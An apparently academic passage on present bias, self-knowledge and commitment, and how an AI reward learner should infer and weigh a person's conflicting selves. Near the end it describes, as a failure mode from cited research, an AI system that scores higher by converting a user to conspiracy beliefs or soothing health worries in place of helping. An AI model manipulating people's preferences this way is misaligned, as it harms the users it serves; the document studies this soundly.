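In the gym example, membership costs 1, exercise takes an effort of 8 the next day, and the health benefit arrives the day after that. Suppose a program is given these facts, along with β = ½ and δ = 1, but not the size of the benefit, b. It then records that the person declines to join.

A time-consistent person joins if b is more than 9, the total cost, so their refusal means that b is at most 9. A naive person values joining at −1 + ½(b − 8) and expects to follow through, so their refusal means that b is at most 10. A sophisticated person knows that self 1 will exercise only if ½b is more than 8, so they expect to waste the fee unless b is more than 16. Their refusal shows only that b is at most 16.

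In general, a person with β = ½ joins only if b is greater than both 10 and 8/β̂. The table shows how much uncertainty remains when a person refuses to join. The last column gives the long-run utility, b − 9, of a membership that binds the person to one session.

| Believed β (β̂) | Largest possible b | Most a binding membership could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (sophisticated) | 16 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 13.3 | 4.3 |
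| 0.7 | 11.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 to 1 (1 is naive) | 10 | 1 |
| Time-consistent (β = 1) | 9 | 0 |

Suppose the program initially thought b was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. After a refusal, the chance that a binding membership would raise long-run utility is 7 in 16 if the person is sophisticated, but only 1 in 10 if they are naive. The sophisticated person may refuse something they would value because they know they wouldn't go.

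The difference is large at realistic values too. With the averages Carrera and colleagues estimated for gym members (β = 0.55 and β̂ = 0.84) and the costs in our example, a refusal means b is at most about 9.8. A learner that wrongly assumed the person was sophisticated would put the limit at about 14.5.

The program can infer more when someone joins and then stays home. If β̂ is 1, b must be between 10 and 16. If β̂ is 0.6, b must be between 13.3 and 16, because someone who expects to be tempted to stay home joins only for a large benefit. In either case, joining and then staying home is evidence that the session was worth attending by long-run utility.

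Foresight can also make a present-biased person look overeager. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe someone who must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, and who misses a sports broadcast worth 3, 8 or 13 respectively. The paper brings a later reward of 12 if written on Friday and 18 otherwise. Saturday is best in the long run, with a total of 10 against 9 on Friday and 5 on Sunday. A sophisticated person with β = ½ writes it on Friday, because they foresee that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday.

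Suppose a learner knows the Friday figures but not the others, and assumes the writer is naive. A naive person would write on Friday only if neither of the other days was worth more than 6 in total. The learner would therefore underestimate Saturday, which is worth 10.

### Who pays for a commitment?

Let b be 12 again, and suppose that for an extra 0.1 the gym sells a membership that binds the person to go. The sophisticated person values it at −1.1 + ½(−8 + 12) = 0.9. They know they would stay home with an ordinary membership, so they value that at −1. They buy the binding one and gain 2.9 in long-run utility.

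The naive person also values the binding membership at 0.9, but values ordinary membership at 1 because they expect to exercise without the commitment. They choose ordinary membership to save the 0.1, then stay home and lose 1. An optional commitment therefore helps only the person who already understands the problem.

If the gym sold only binding memberships, the naive person would compare 0.9 with 0 and join, and both the naive and the sophisticated person would gain 2.9. A program that serves the long-run self could therefore help a naive person more by choosing which options to present than by adding a commitment option.

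Commitments that rely on a fine have a further problem. In this example, self 1 goes to the gym only if the fine for skipping is more than 2. Suppose ordinary membership still costs 1, and the gym also offers a free contract that charges 1.5 for skipping.

| Believed β (β̂) | What the person does | Long-run utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Foresees that the fine won't work and doesn't join | 0 |
| 0.6 | Joins, signs the contract, skips and pays the fine | −2.5 |
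| 1 | Joins without the contract and skips | −1 |

The person in the middle row expects self 1 to fall short by only 0.8 (0.6 × 12 is 7.2, against an effort of 8), and so thinks a fine of 1.5 will be enough. Anyone with a β̂ between about 0.54 and 0.67 makes this mistake. Partial self-knowledge leaves people worse off here than none, and someone who became more self-aware would stop signing.

People also seem to choose penalties that are too weak in practice. *When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment that offered low-income people a savings account with regular installments and let them choose their own plan and default penalty. Average savings rose substantially, but 55 percent of the clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set their penalties too low.

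### Does taking a commitment reveal self-awareness?

Only someone with a β̂ below 1 has a reason to pay for a commitment, so economists often treat buying one as proof of self-awareness. Carrera and colleagues tested this inference on their gym members.

Members chose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 paid only if they came at least 8, 12 or 16 times in four weeks. At these thresholds, 64, 49 and 32 percent respectively chose the conditional payment, which meant risking $80 to put pressure on themselves. Members randomly given the 12-visit condition came 3.51 more times on average. From this evidence alone, one would conclude that many members knew they had a self-control problem and that the contracts helped.

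But Carrera and colleagues also offered the $80 on condition that members came *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 percent took these contracts, though almost nobody should want to pay for a commitment to exercise less. About half of those who accepted a contract to come more often also accepted one to come less often. Members who expected to come much more often than the limit allowed were nearly as likely to take the fewer-visits contracts as those who expected to stay below it.

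The researchers ruled out the possibility that people had confused the two contracts or stopped paying attention. They think many people make large errors in valuing unfamiliar incentives, so some accept offers that don't suit them. A program that treated each accepted contract as a sign of a low β̂ would often be picking up these errors instead.

They also measured how much more members would pay for a per-visit reward than they expected to collect from it, which doesn't require a yes-or-no decision. Someone who expects to go 8 times but would pay $10 for an extra $1 per visit would be paying $2 to make their later selves go more. By this measure, members valued each additional visit by their later selves at between $1.78 and $3.00 on average.

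This premium was higher among people who seemed more self-aware by other measures, but it was unrelated to who took the contracts. It also can't distinguish a fully naive person from one with no bias, because neither expects lapses and so neither would pay a premium.

The most direct test changed people's beliefs by showing randomly chosen gym members their own past attendance and telling them that members of their gym tended to overestimate future visits. Their average β̂ fell from 0.86 to 0.78, so they foresaw about half of their present bias instead of less than a third. They paid a higher premium for incentives that would change their behavior, but they took fewer contracts committing them to exercise more.

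The gym example with the weak fine suggests why. People who become more realistic about their later selves also become more realistic about paying the fine. Uncertainty has the same effect, since even a sophisticated person may fall ill and miss the target.

Like the 12-visit contract described earlier, the contracts for 8 and 16 visits lowered the long-run utility of the people who took them, by about $8 and $11 on average. Many of them missed the threshold and lost the money. Others put off their visits at the start of the month and then came too often at the end. Carrera and colleagues calculate that a subsidy of $7.54 per visit would be the best incentive. A subsidy can help people who don't know they are present-biased, because they don't have to choose it.

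### Better ways to detect naivety

Commitment choices are more informative when a learner can compare them with what the person does later. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2020), in *Naivete about Temptation and Self-Control*, define naivety without reference to β or β̂. Suppose someone prefers, in advance, going to the gym to staying home. If they would rather have the option of going than be committed to staying home, they must expect to go. A naive person expects to go and then stays home, while a sophisticated person values the option exactly when they will use it.

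On this definition, the learner should ask whether the person would pay to add the better option, not whether they would pay to remove the worse one. Ahn and colleagues describe someone who orders salad but prefers a restaurant with no dessert, because turning down cake is unpleasant. Paying to avoid cake therefore doesn't show that they expect to eat it. Someone who buys an ordinary gym membership is paying to add an option. If they never go, and nothing unexpected happened in the meantime, they were probably naive.

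Le Yaouanq (2015), in *Anticipating preference reversals*, uses a lottery to measure how naive a person is. Suppose a gym member prefers in advance to go but will go on only 30 percent of mornings. The learner offers to replace the morning's decision with a random draw that sends the member to the gym with probability κ and keeps them home otherwise. The member should accept any κ above the chance they expect of going on their own. If they accept only when κ is above 70 percent, they expect to go on 70 percent of mornings, so they overestimate their attendance by 40 percentage points.

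The lottery and the free choice lead to the same two outcomes, so the member's answer depends only on how often they expect each one. It doesn't depend on how much they like the gym, so the learner need not know b. But the method assumes that the member is sure in advance that going is better. Someone who might reasonably prefer to stay home on some mornings would also refuse the lottery, and the learner could mistake them for naive.

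Le Yaouanq tested the method on forgetfulness instead of temptation. Participants could earn a prize on each of ten days by remembering to log in to a website. Beforehand, they stated the lottery they would accept instead of relying on their memory. By comparing these lotteries with how often participants remembered, he classified 56 percent as naive, 29 percent as sophisticated and 15 percent as too pessimistic. Most of the naive participants knew that they would sometimes forget but underestimated how often. People who are naive about their memory may not be equally naive about exercise, so these shares can't be assumed to hold for gym attendance.

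### Borrowers who know they will be back

People who have repeatedly seen themselves fail can be much less naive. Payday loans are small loans due on the borrower's next payday. They typically cost $15 per $100 borrowed for two weeks, or about 391 percent a year. Most borrowers soon take out another loan, and critics see this repeat borrowing as a trap for people who wrongly expect to get out of debt.

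Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, surveyed customers at 41 stores of a large lender in Indiana in early 2019. They asked 1,205 borrowers how likely they were to take out another payday loan within eight weeks, then checked a state database that records loans from every lender. The borrowers' average prediction was 70 percent. In a randomly chosen control group, which got no reward for staying out of debt, 74 percent borrowed again.

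The researchers didn't pay people for accurate predictions, because someone who wants their later self to borrow less could then understate their expected borrowing to give that self a reason to stay out of debt. If people also understated it without payment, their true expectations were even closer to what they actually borrowed, or above it.

Borrowers who had taken out three or fewer loans in the previous six months, about a quarter of the sample, underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points. More frequent borrowers were about right on average. Allcott and colleagues also asked 103 researchers, regulators and other specialists to guess the results. These specialists predicted that the average borrower would underestimate the chance by 30 points.

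People can know that they will borrow again and still be unhappy about it. The borrowers chose between a certain payment and $100 that they would receive only if they stayed debt-free for eight weeks. Suppose someone expects a 70 percent chance of borrowing without the incentive and a 50 percent chance with it. The incentive is like a gift of $100 combined with a $100 rise in the price of borrowing. The price rise costs them about $60 on average, so a time-consistent person who doesn't mind risk would value the offer at about $40.

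On average, people valued it 30 percent more than such a person would, even though their other answers showed that they disliked risk. They seem to have wanted the extra pressure. When asked directly, 54 percent said they would "very much" like extra motivation to avoid payday debt, and 10 percent said they would not like it at all.

From these answers, Allcott and colleagues estimated an average β between 0.74 and 0.83, depending on the assumptions about risk, and an average β̂ between 0.76 and 0.87. The borrowers foresaw most of their present bias, whereas the gym members foresaw about a third of theirs. The researchers suggest that payday borrowers learn because the stakes are high and the feedback is clear. So a learner can't estimate a person's β̂ from their borrowing and use it for their exercise, and β̂ may change as the person gains experience.

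Of about 13,000 people who took out loans in the stores on survey days, only some 2,100 completed the survey, and the analysis uses only the 1,205 who passed its checks. The average could also be accurate even if some people were too hopeful and others too gloomy. The researchers conclude that few borrowers are very naive, but that conclusion depends on their assumption that nobody overestimates their own present bias.

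Allcott and colleagues use both estimates in their welfare calculations. With loans capped at $500, borrowers get 89 to 96 percent of the benefit that a time-consistent borrower would get, so a ban on payday loans makes them worse off in the model. Limits on repeated borrowing help in some versions of the model because they push people toward the faster repayment that their long-run selves want. Allcott and colleagues measure welfare by long-run utility, which they note is controversial, and they think other criteria would probably make most regulation look even worse.

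### Does foresight make people better off?

Self-knowledge can hurt people, as in the earlier film example, even though the payday results might suggest that it protects them. In a longer version, O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine someone with a coupon for one film in the next four weeks. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order. The table shows the value of each film to each week's self, with β = ½ and δ = 1, if selves ignore the past.

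| Film seen | Self 1 | Self 2 | Self 3 | Self 4 | Long-run utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Week 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Week 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Week 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 13 | 13 |

The naive person plans to wait for the last film and does so for two weeks, but gives in in week 3, because 8 now is more than half of 13. The sophisticated person knows they would do the same in week 3. They therefore expect to take the 5 in week 2, since waiting would bring only the 8, which counts as 4. So in week 1 they choose between 3 now and 5 next week, which counts as 2.5, and they see the worst film at once.

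Both people have the same utilities and present bias, so one table gives both sets of outcomes. Measured by long-run utility, the naive person loses 5 compared with the best film, and the sophisticated person loses 10. The Pareto criterion also ranks the naive person's film above the sophisticated person's, because selves 1, 2 and 3 prefer it and self 4 is indifferent. This ranking would still hold if the selves counted past films in full.

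The naive person's long-run utility would be higher with the last film, but the Pareto criterion can't rank it above the 8, because self 3 prefers the 8. A program that follows the Pareto criterion could therefore move the sophisticated person from the first film to the last, but it would have no grounds for stopping the naive person from seeing the 8 in week 3.

When the cost comes first, the sophisticated person does better than the naive one. Suppose the person has to miss one of the four Saturday films to write a report. The long-run self would skip the film worth 3. The naive person keeps putting the report off and misses the film worth 13, while the sophisticated person writes it in week 2 and misses the film worth 5. Every self prefers the sophisticated person's outcome to the naive person's.

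O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when a single task has an immediate cost, a sophisticated person always reaches a Pareto optimal outcome, while a naive person may not. When the reward is immediate instead, the naive person always reaches one, while the sophisticated person may not.

Foresight sometimes helps even when rewards are immediate. Suppose someone has one free evening in the next three weeks. They can see a film worth 3 now, go to a party next week that brings 10 followed by a hangover of 12, or see a film worth 7 in the last week. A naive person with β = ½ skips the first film, planning to see the last one, but then goes to the party, for a total of −2. A sophisticated person foresees that they would go to the party, so they see the first film and get 3.

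Foresight can also help when a person has more than one reward to collect. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, the films are worth 6, 11 and 21. With one ticket, the sophisticated person sees the film worth 6 and the naive person sees the one worth 11. With two tickets and at most one film a week, the sophisticated person skips the first film because that commits them to seeing the other two, for a total of 32. The naive person sees the first two, for a total of 17. A learner therefore has to work out the particular problem before concluding that a naive person needs more or less help than a sophisticated one.

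### Does the ranking of outcomes depend on foresight?

Long-run utility depends on u and δ, and each self's own utility depends on u, β and δ. Neither depends on β̂, so the long-run criterion, the Pareto criterion and the sums over selves each rank two given paths the same way for a naive person as for a sophisticated one. A program that uses any of these criteria needs β̂ only to estimate the utilities and to predict what the person will do.

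By contrast, the unambiguous choice relation P* is based on whether the person would ever pick one path when another was available, and that choice depends on what they expect to happen after each step. As we saw earlier, P* can't rank the path (2, 8, 8) above (9, 0, 0) for a sophisticated person with β = ½ and δ = 1, because in one decision tree self 0 takes the 9 to stop self 1 from giving up the two 8s for an immediate 12.1.

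A naive person in the same tree passes up the 9 because they expect to stay with the two 8s, which makes that path worth 10 to them. On day 1 they switch to the 12.1. They were wrong about what they would do, but they didn't choose (9, 0, 0) over (2, 8, 8).

No decision tree would lead a naive person to end up with (9, 0, 0) when (2, 8, 8) is available. They value (2, 8, 8) at 10 at the start, so they would pass it up only for a plan that looks at least as good. Any such plan that starts with 9 must include a later payoff, and no later self would give up that payoff for nothing. P* therefore ranks (2, 8, 8) above (9, 0, 0) for the naive person but not for the sophisticated one.

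The opposite can also happen. For a sophisticated person, P* ranks (10, 0, 0) above (0, 8, 8), but consider this tree.

- On day 0, the person either takes 10 and gets nothing afterward, or takes nothing and continues.
- On day 1, a person who continued either takes 8 that day and 8 the next, or waits and gets 22 on the last day.

The naive person continues because they expect to get the 22, which is worth 11 to them on day 0, more than the 10 they could take. On day 1, the two 8s are worth 12 to them and the 22 is still worth 11, so they take the 8s. They end up with (0, 8, 8) when they could have had (10, 0, 0), and P* does not rank these two paths. The sophisticated person would have foreseen the switch and taken the 10.

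The same trick gives a general rule for three days. Suppose path B gives x, y and z on successive days, and the tree offers a large payment on the last day in place of y and z. Self 1 will give up the payment for y and z if it is worth less to them than y + ½z. Self 0 also gives the payment half weight, so it can make continuing look almost as good as x + y + ½z. A naive person can therefore end up with B instead of A if x + y + ½z is greater than Self 0's utility from A. If it is smaller, P* ranks A above B.

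Except for the weight on the last day, x + y + ½z is B's long-run utility. The same argument works for longer paths, where the last day matters less, so P* can rank many more pairs of paths for a naive person than for a sophisticated one. In the earlier case of a year of days with β = 0.95 and δ close to 1, P* couldn't rank 1 unit of utility a day above a tenth of a unit a day for a sophisticated person, but for a naive person it ranks 1 unit a day above anything less than about 0.95 a day.

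It seems odd to be surer about what is good for someone because they are worse at predicting their own behavior. The extra rankings come from decision trees in which the sophisticated person turns down a good path for fear of what a later self will do, and the naive person never does. This difference affects what each person chooses, but it is hard to see why it should affect which path is better for them.

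Bernheim and Rangel's proposal to drop choices based on a misunderstanding could limit the effect, since one cause they list is a wrong forecast of a choice's consequences. A naive member who buys an ordinary membership expecting to use it fits that description. The learner could support this with outside evidence, such as the gap between the member's forecast and their attendance, but would then need to know β̂ to decide which choices to drop.

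Their other proposal, to keep only choices that settle everything at once, removes the dependence on β̂. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that naive and sophisticated people make the same one-shot choice, because neither has a later decision to predict. Both value joining at 0.9 and join when offered a single choice between a binding membership at 1.1 and no membership.

The choice between binding and ordinary membership is not one-shot, because the ordinary one leaves the next morning's decision open. The naive person's refusal to pay 0.1 extra therefore doesn't count as evidence against the binding membership. Naive people have no reason to look for binding offers, so a learner that uses one-shot choices will usually have to offer them itself, without including an option that leaves a later decision open.

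## How should a learner decide when both the criterion and the person's self-knowledge are uncertain?

A program that observes someone turn down a gym membership is uncertain about facts such as how large their health benefit would be, how strong their present bias is (β) and how much of that bias they foresee (β̂). It is also uncertain about which self's utility should determine whether a session would be good for them.

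More data can reduce the factual uncertainty, although people may change while the learner watches them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a program that infers the goals of someone who is still learning how to pursue them. They prove guarantees for some methods of inference and show that no such guarantee is possible in other settings. The person they model gradually approaches the best behavior, but someone who knows all about their present bias may keep acting on it and never do so.

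More data about choices doesn't reduce the normative uncertainty, because the fitted model predicts the same behavior whichever self counts. A program that starts with equal probability on the long-run self and the acting self will still weight them equally after recording a thousand mornings when the member stayed in bed.

Other facts can affect the normative question indirectly. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper about people whose moral judgments shift over time, separates legitimate changes, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. It concludes that one has to know what caused a change to tell which kind it is. This fits Bernheim's definition of a mistake, by which misreading the timetable is a reason to discount a cancellation but present bias alone is not.

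### A planner who doesn't know which choices to trust

Naik and Reck treat the normative question as a planner's decision under uncertainty. A frame is their term for roughly what Bernheim and Rangel call an ancillary condition, which affects what a person chooses but not what is good for them. For a present-biased person, the frame is the date from which they look at their options. The approach rests on three assumptions:

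- The person has a complete and consistent ranking of what they should choose.
- As long as the frame stays the same, their choices are consistent.
- In at least one frame, their choices follow the ranking of what they should choose.

The planner doesn't know which frame that is. Bernheim, who doubts that people carry complete preferences in their heads, would reject the ranking itself. Naik and Reck think the ranking is easier to accept if the right frame may be unknown, or even unknowable. Their second assumption excludes people like the shopper who never opened the second page of search results, because that shopper's choices can be inconsistent within a single frame.

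An option that is better in every frame is better for the person. When the frames disagree, the planner has to trade them off, and Naik and Reck show that the only information the planner can use is the person's utility in each frame. Suppose the planner ranked one of two options lower even though both gave the same utility in every frame. Adding a tiny amount of something the person always wants more of would make the lower-ranked option better in every frame. If the amount were small enough, the planner would still rank that option lower, which violates the rule that an option better in every frame is better for the person.

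With a further condition from the theory of choice under risk, the planner must maximize a weighted sum:

w(x) = ψ(1)u(x, 1) + ψ(2)u(x, 2) + ...

Here u(x, i) is the utility of option x in frame i, and the weights ψ add up to 1. A weight can represent the probability that a frame is the right one, or a judgment about how much that frame should count. Under the earlier assumption about the past, equal weights on the selves give the long-run criterion.

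The planner may also care about how far the frames disagree. Someone who measures welfare in money, for example, may think that a loss of $5 matters more than a gain of $5. Naik and Reck show that such a planner's objective is roughly

average − (k/2) × variance

where the average and the variance are taken over the frames, and k measures the planner's aversion to risk.

Suppose a membership costs 1 and binds the sophisticated gym member from the earlier examples to one session. It is worth 3 in long-run utility and −2 to self 1. If a planner weights these two values equally, their average is 0.5 and their variance is 6.25, so a planner with k above 0.16 would not sign the member up.

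Such a planner would look for an arrangement whose utility is more similar under the two views. Rasmusen's payment between selves is one such arrangement for someone who can't already move money between days. Moving 6 from the next day to the morning of the session leaves long-run utility at 3 and raises self 1's utility to 1, so the average rises to 2 and the variance falls to 1.

### When no set of weights seems right

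A planner may have no good reason to choose one set of weights over another. For this case, Naik and Reck adapt a theory of ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that can't be expressed as a single probability. Under the max-min rule, the planner considers a set of possible weights, finds the worst weighted sum each policy could have within that set, and picks the policy whose worst sum is best.

If the set includes every possible weighting, the planner judges a policy only by the frame in which it looks worst, much as John Rawls judged a society by its worst-off members. The set can instead include only weights close to the planner's best guess, which suits a planner who has an opinion but doesn't fully trust it.

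Under present bias, the most cautious planner, who follows the max-min rule, adopts the long-run criterion if utility never falls below zero. In Naik and Reck's formula, every self weights other days by β, and the imaginary self before the first day has no day of its own to count in full. Every real self has the same total as this imaginary self plus something extra for its own day. The imaginary self therefore always has the lowest total, which makes the long-run frame the worst one.

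The gym example shows how much this depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. The table gives each self's utility under their formula, first with the usual numbers and then with 8 added to every day's utility. Adding 8 changes none of the person's choices.

| | Imaginary self | Self 0 | Self 1 | Self 2 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and exercise | 1.5 | 1 | −2.5 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
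| Do not buy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy and exercise, 8 added per day | 13.5 | 17 | 13.5 | 23.5 | 13.5 |
| Do not buy, 8 added per day | 12 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 12 |

The max-min planner leaves the person alone under the usual numbers but signs them up under the shifted ones. Naik and Reck say it is debatable whether their result is a new argument for the long-run criterion or "an artefact of a dubious level comparability assumption". It seems to be an artefact, because shifting the numbers changes the planner's decision. Anyone who uses the max-min rule first has to find a situation in which the person is equally well off in every frame, and measure gains and losses from there. For the gym, not joining is a natural baseline.

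Given such a baseline, caution about the criterion can still lead to intervention. Naik and Reck work out the best corrective tax when the planner is unsure whether a behavior reflects a bias or an unusual preference. If the planner puts weight p on the view that β is a genuine preference, the best tax is (1 − p) times the tax that would fully correct the bias.

In the earlier snack example, with a harm of 10 and β = 0.7, the full tax is 3. If p is 0.4, the best tax is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If the planner knows only that p is between 0.2 and 0.7, the max-min tax is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. A person who eats snacks looks worse off if β is an error than if it is a preference, so the planner's worst case is p = 0.2, where β is most likely to be an error.

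For exercise, the worst case is the opposite one, p = 0.7, because a person who exercises looks worse off if self 1 is right. A full correction for the gym member would be a subsidy of 6, the half of the health benefit that self 1 ignores. At p = 0.7 the subsidy falls to 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. Self 1 needs at least 2 to go, so the gym member stays home. The same cautious planner therefore corrects overeating firmly but subsidizes exercise too little to change behavior.

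Naik and Reck also apply their rules to defaults, such as whether the car comes automatically. People often keep a default because changing it takes effort. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Rationalizations and mistakes*, pointed out that the penalty for switching that economists put in a model to explain this may be a real loss to the person or only a device that makes the model fit.

If the planner knows what the person would pick in an active choice, that option is the best default whatever the weights are. Otherwise the planner can make the default the option that seems best on average, or set a deliberately bad default so that people choose for themselves. Forcing a choice is attractive only if the effort of choosing isn't a real loss. In the case Naik and Reck solve, a planner who is sufficiently unsure about this sets the default that is best on average. The model assumes that active choices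 contain no mistakes, but a gym member may actively choose one option in the evening and another the next morning.

### One refusal, two explanations

The two kinds of uncertainty usually occur together. Suppose someone declines an ordinary gym membership. With probability q they are sophisticated, have β = ½ and a health benefit of 12, and declined because they knew they wouldn't go. Otherwise they are time-consistent, have a benefit of 8, and declined because exercise isn't worth it to them. The program could sign them up for a membership that binds them to one session. The table shows what they would gain compared with not joining.

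| The person | Probability | Long-run utility | Self 1's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated, benefit of 12 | q | 3 | −2 |
| Time-consistent, benefit of 8 | 1 − q | −1 | 0 |

By long-run utility, binding the person is worth 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1 on average, so it pays if q is more than ¼. Now let the program put a weight of w on long-run utility and 1 − w on self 1's utility. With q = ½, binding the person is worth

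½[3w − 2(1 − w)] + ½(−w) = 2w − 1

and pays only if w is more than ½.

The thresholds depend on each other. If the program became certain that the person was sophisticated, a weight of just over 0.4 on the long-run self would be enough, and no evidence about the person could lower that figure. If q were below ¼, no weight would be high enough.

With q = ½ and no view about w, a max-min planner judges binding the person by the worst case, where only self 1 counts. Binding is then worth −1, so the planner doesn't do it. If the planner is sure that w is between 0.6 and 0.9, binding is worth 0.2 in the worst case, so the planner binds the person.

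The program could offer the binding membership and let the person choose. The sophisticated person, who values it at 1, accepts, and the time-consistent person, who values it at −1, refuses. With q = ½, the offer yields 1.5 in long-run utility, compared with 1 for binding everyone, because people who have no use for the membership can refuse it.

The person's response to the offer shows which of the two people the program faces, but not whether self 1's loss of 2 should count. Under the max-min rule, the program shouldn't make the offer. If the person can't borrow, adding Rasmusen's payment removes that objection too, and the time-consistent person still refuses and loses nothing.

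The scheme fails when the person is naive. Suppose someone with β = ½ and a health benefit of 9.5 expects to follow through on any plan. They value both the ordinary and the binding membership at −1 + ½(−8 + 9.5) = −0.25 and refuse both, although a session would raise their long-run utility by 0.5. They look exactly like a time-consistent person who doesn't want to exercise. By the earlier bounds on the benefit, a naive person who refuses both memberships loses at most 1 in long-run utility per session. Naive people who lose more join but see no need for the binding version.

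### What should the learner hand over?

A reward learner usually passes its result to a separate planner, which picks the system's actions. The form of that result affects what the planner can do, as the example of the person who declined the membership shows.

The learner's simplest output is a single, averaged reward function. With q = ½, the average health benefit is 10, and a binding session would be worth 1 by long-run utility. That is the right average for a program that has to bind everyone or no one. But a time-consistent person with a benefit of 10 would have joined, so the averaged function contradicts the refusal it was inferred from. It also predicts that everyone will accept a binding membership, when only half would, so a planner relying on it would see no advantage in asking people rather than deciding for them.

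The learner could instead output a posterior, a list of possible reward functions with the probability of each given the data. If the posterior keeps benefits of 12 and 8 as separate possibilities, the planner can calculate that learning which is true raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.5.

A posterior becomes misleading if it also includes "long-run utility" and "the acting self's utility" as rival hypotheses about what the person wants. The planner may then wait for more data or take up the person's time with questions, though neither can settle which self counts.

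A partial ranking leaves the normative question open. It would not rank the binding session against doing nothing, because self 1 objects if the person is sophisticated and the long-run self objects if they aren't. This reflects the conflict accurately, but, as with the Pareto criterion, the planner's default action then determines what happens, and nobody may have thought of that default as a welfare judgment.

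The learner could also output the fitted parameters, with their uncertainty, and leave the welfare rule as a separate setting. The planner can then compute 4q − 1 or 2w − 1, and someone who disagrees with the weight w can change it without fitting the model again. They can also check how sensitive a decision is to w. With q = ½, every w above ½ leads to the same action, so two people who favor 0.6 and 0.9 don't need to settle their disagreement before acting.

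This output is larger and harder to use, and it still leaves the utilities ambiguous. Members A and B, who behave identically, remain separate possibilities. The output also shows how far the person misjudges themselves, which is what a lender or a gym would need to exploit them.

### Acting for the person and shaping their choices

Whether the planner needs β and β̂ depends on who takes the final action. In the library example, the fine is $10 today, $15 next week or $25 the week after. If a program has authority to pay from the borrower's account and serves the long-run self, it needs only these three amounts, and it pays $10 today whatever the borrower's β and β̂ are.

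Now suppose the program can't pay the borrower but can add a charge to next week's fine to get the borrower to pay today. The charge required depends on both β and β̂.

| Borrower | Behavior without the charge | Charge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, β = 0.5 | Pays $25 in the last week | More than $5 |
| Naive, β = 0.65 | Pays $15 next week | About 40 cents |
| Sophisticated, β = 0.5 | Pays $10 today | None |

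All three borrowers have the same utilities, so a learner that kept only those couldn't tell them apart. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, reach a general form of this conclusion for a planner who chooses which options to offer a varied population. The best policy depends on people's preferences multiplied by the probabilities that people with those preferences make each choice, so an error in either can lead to the wrong policy.

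Naik and Reck build the same distinction into their planner's problem. The planner judges outcomes by the weighted utilities but can bring about only outcomes the person will choose in the frame where they decide. An agent that acts directly for the person doesn't face that constraint.

*Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) studies a case of shaping. A person with present bias works through a network of tasks toward a goal, always taking the step that looks best at the moment. A guide who understands the bias tries to steer them through certain required tasks without making them give up. The paper analyzes how hard such guidance is to compute. A guide who assumed the person was time-consistent could easily choose a route that seems efficient but that the person abandons halfway.

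Even when an agent acts directly, the learner needs β and β̂ to infer the person's utilities, and β stays in the welfare calculation if the rule gives any weight to the acting self. If the person can cancel the agent's action, the agent is again influencing a choice rather than making it. For example, a program that sends a car to take a member to the gym needs both parameters because the member must still choose to exercise.

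### Preferences that the system itself can change

Present bias is one case of a wider problem in AI research. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what a system should optimize when a person's reward function changes over time, partly because of the system. In one of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food.

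They call a setting normatively ambiguous when no single course of action is best under every reward function the person might come to have. They compare eight objectives for such settings. Here are six of them, applied to the gym member on the morning of day 1, with a health benefit of 12, β = ½ and δ = 1.

| Objective | Who judges the session | Value of going | Send the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
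| Myopic | Self 1, counting only today | −8 | No |
| Initial, if the program starts that morning | Self 1 | −2 | No |
| Initial, if it starts the evening before | Self 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Real-time | Each day's own self judges that day | 4 | Yes |
| Final | Self 2, ignoring the past | 12 | Yes |
| Privileged | One chosen view, here the long-run self | 4 | Yes |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every self, compared with doing nothing | −2 for self 1 | No |

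The real-time objective gives the same value as long-run utility because each self counts its own day in full, so adding up those judgments cancels the present bias. The remaining two objectives depend on how the person's judgments would have changed without the system. They match the real-time objective here because the car doesn't change what the member cares about.

Carroll and colleagues nevertheless reject the real-time objective as a general answer, because it can reward a system for changing the person. In their example, Bob at first values being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once he believes them, he values each further one at 100, so over three or more steps the system scores higher by converting him. Alice's assistant could similarly learn that calming her worries about her health satisfies her more than helping her eat well. The equivalent for a gym program would be persuading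 the member that fitness doesn't matter.

Carroll and colleagues class methods that correct for cognitive biases, such as that of Evans and colleagues, under the privileged objective. This objective works if the chosen reward function is the right one, but choosing it requires a normative stance. They reach this conclusion while assuming that the system knows all the person's reward functions and how they change, so better inference wouldn't remove the difficulty.

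Their own proposal selects policies that every reward function rates at least as highly as doing nothing and that no other such policy improves on. They admit that doing nothing may often be the only policy left. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, emphasize this problem and instead propose limits on how a system may influence a person. One caps the total conflict over time between the person's short-term wants and longer-term values. Another caps how much the person, as they are at the end, would object to what happened.

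For a present-biased person, the final self's judgment is a weak safeguard on its own. If self 2 ignores the past, it is as happy with the boot camp from the earlier example, with an effort of 40, as with an ordinary session. The cap on conflict would have to rule out the boot camp. Kanwal and Tran present their limits as a sketch, and someone still has to choose how much conflict to allow, a judgment much like choosing w.

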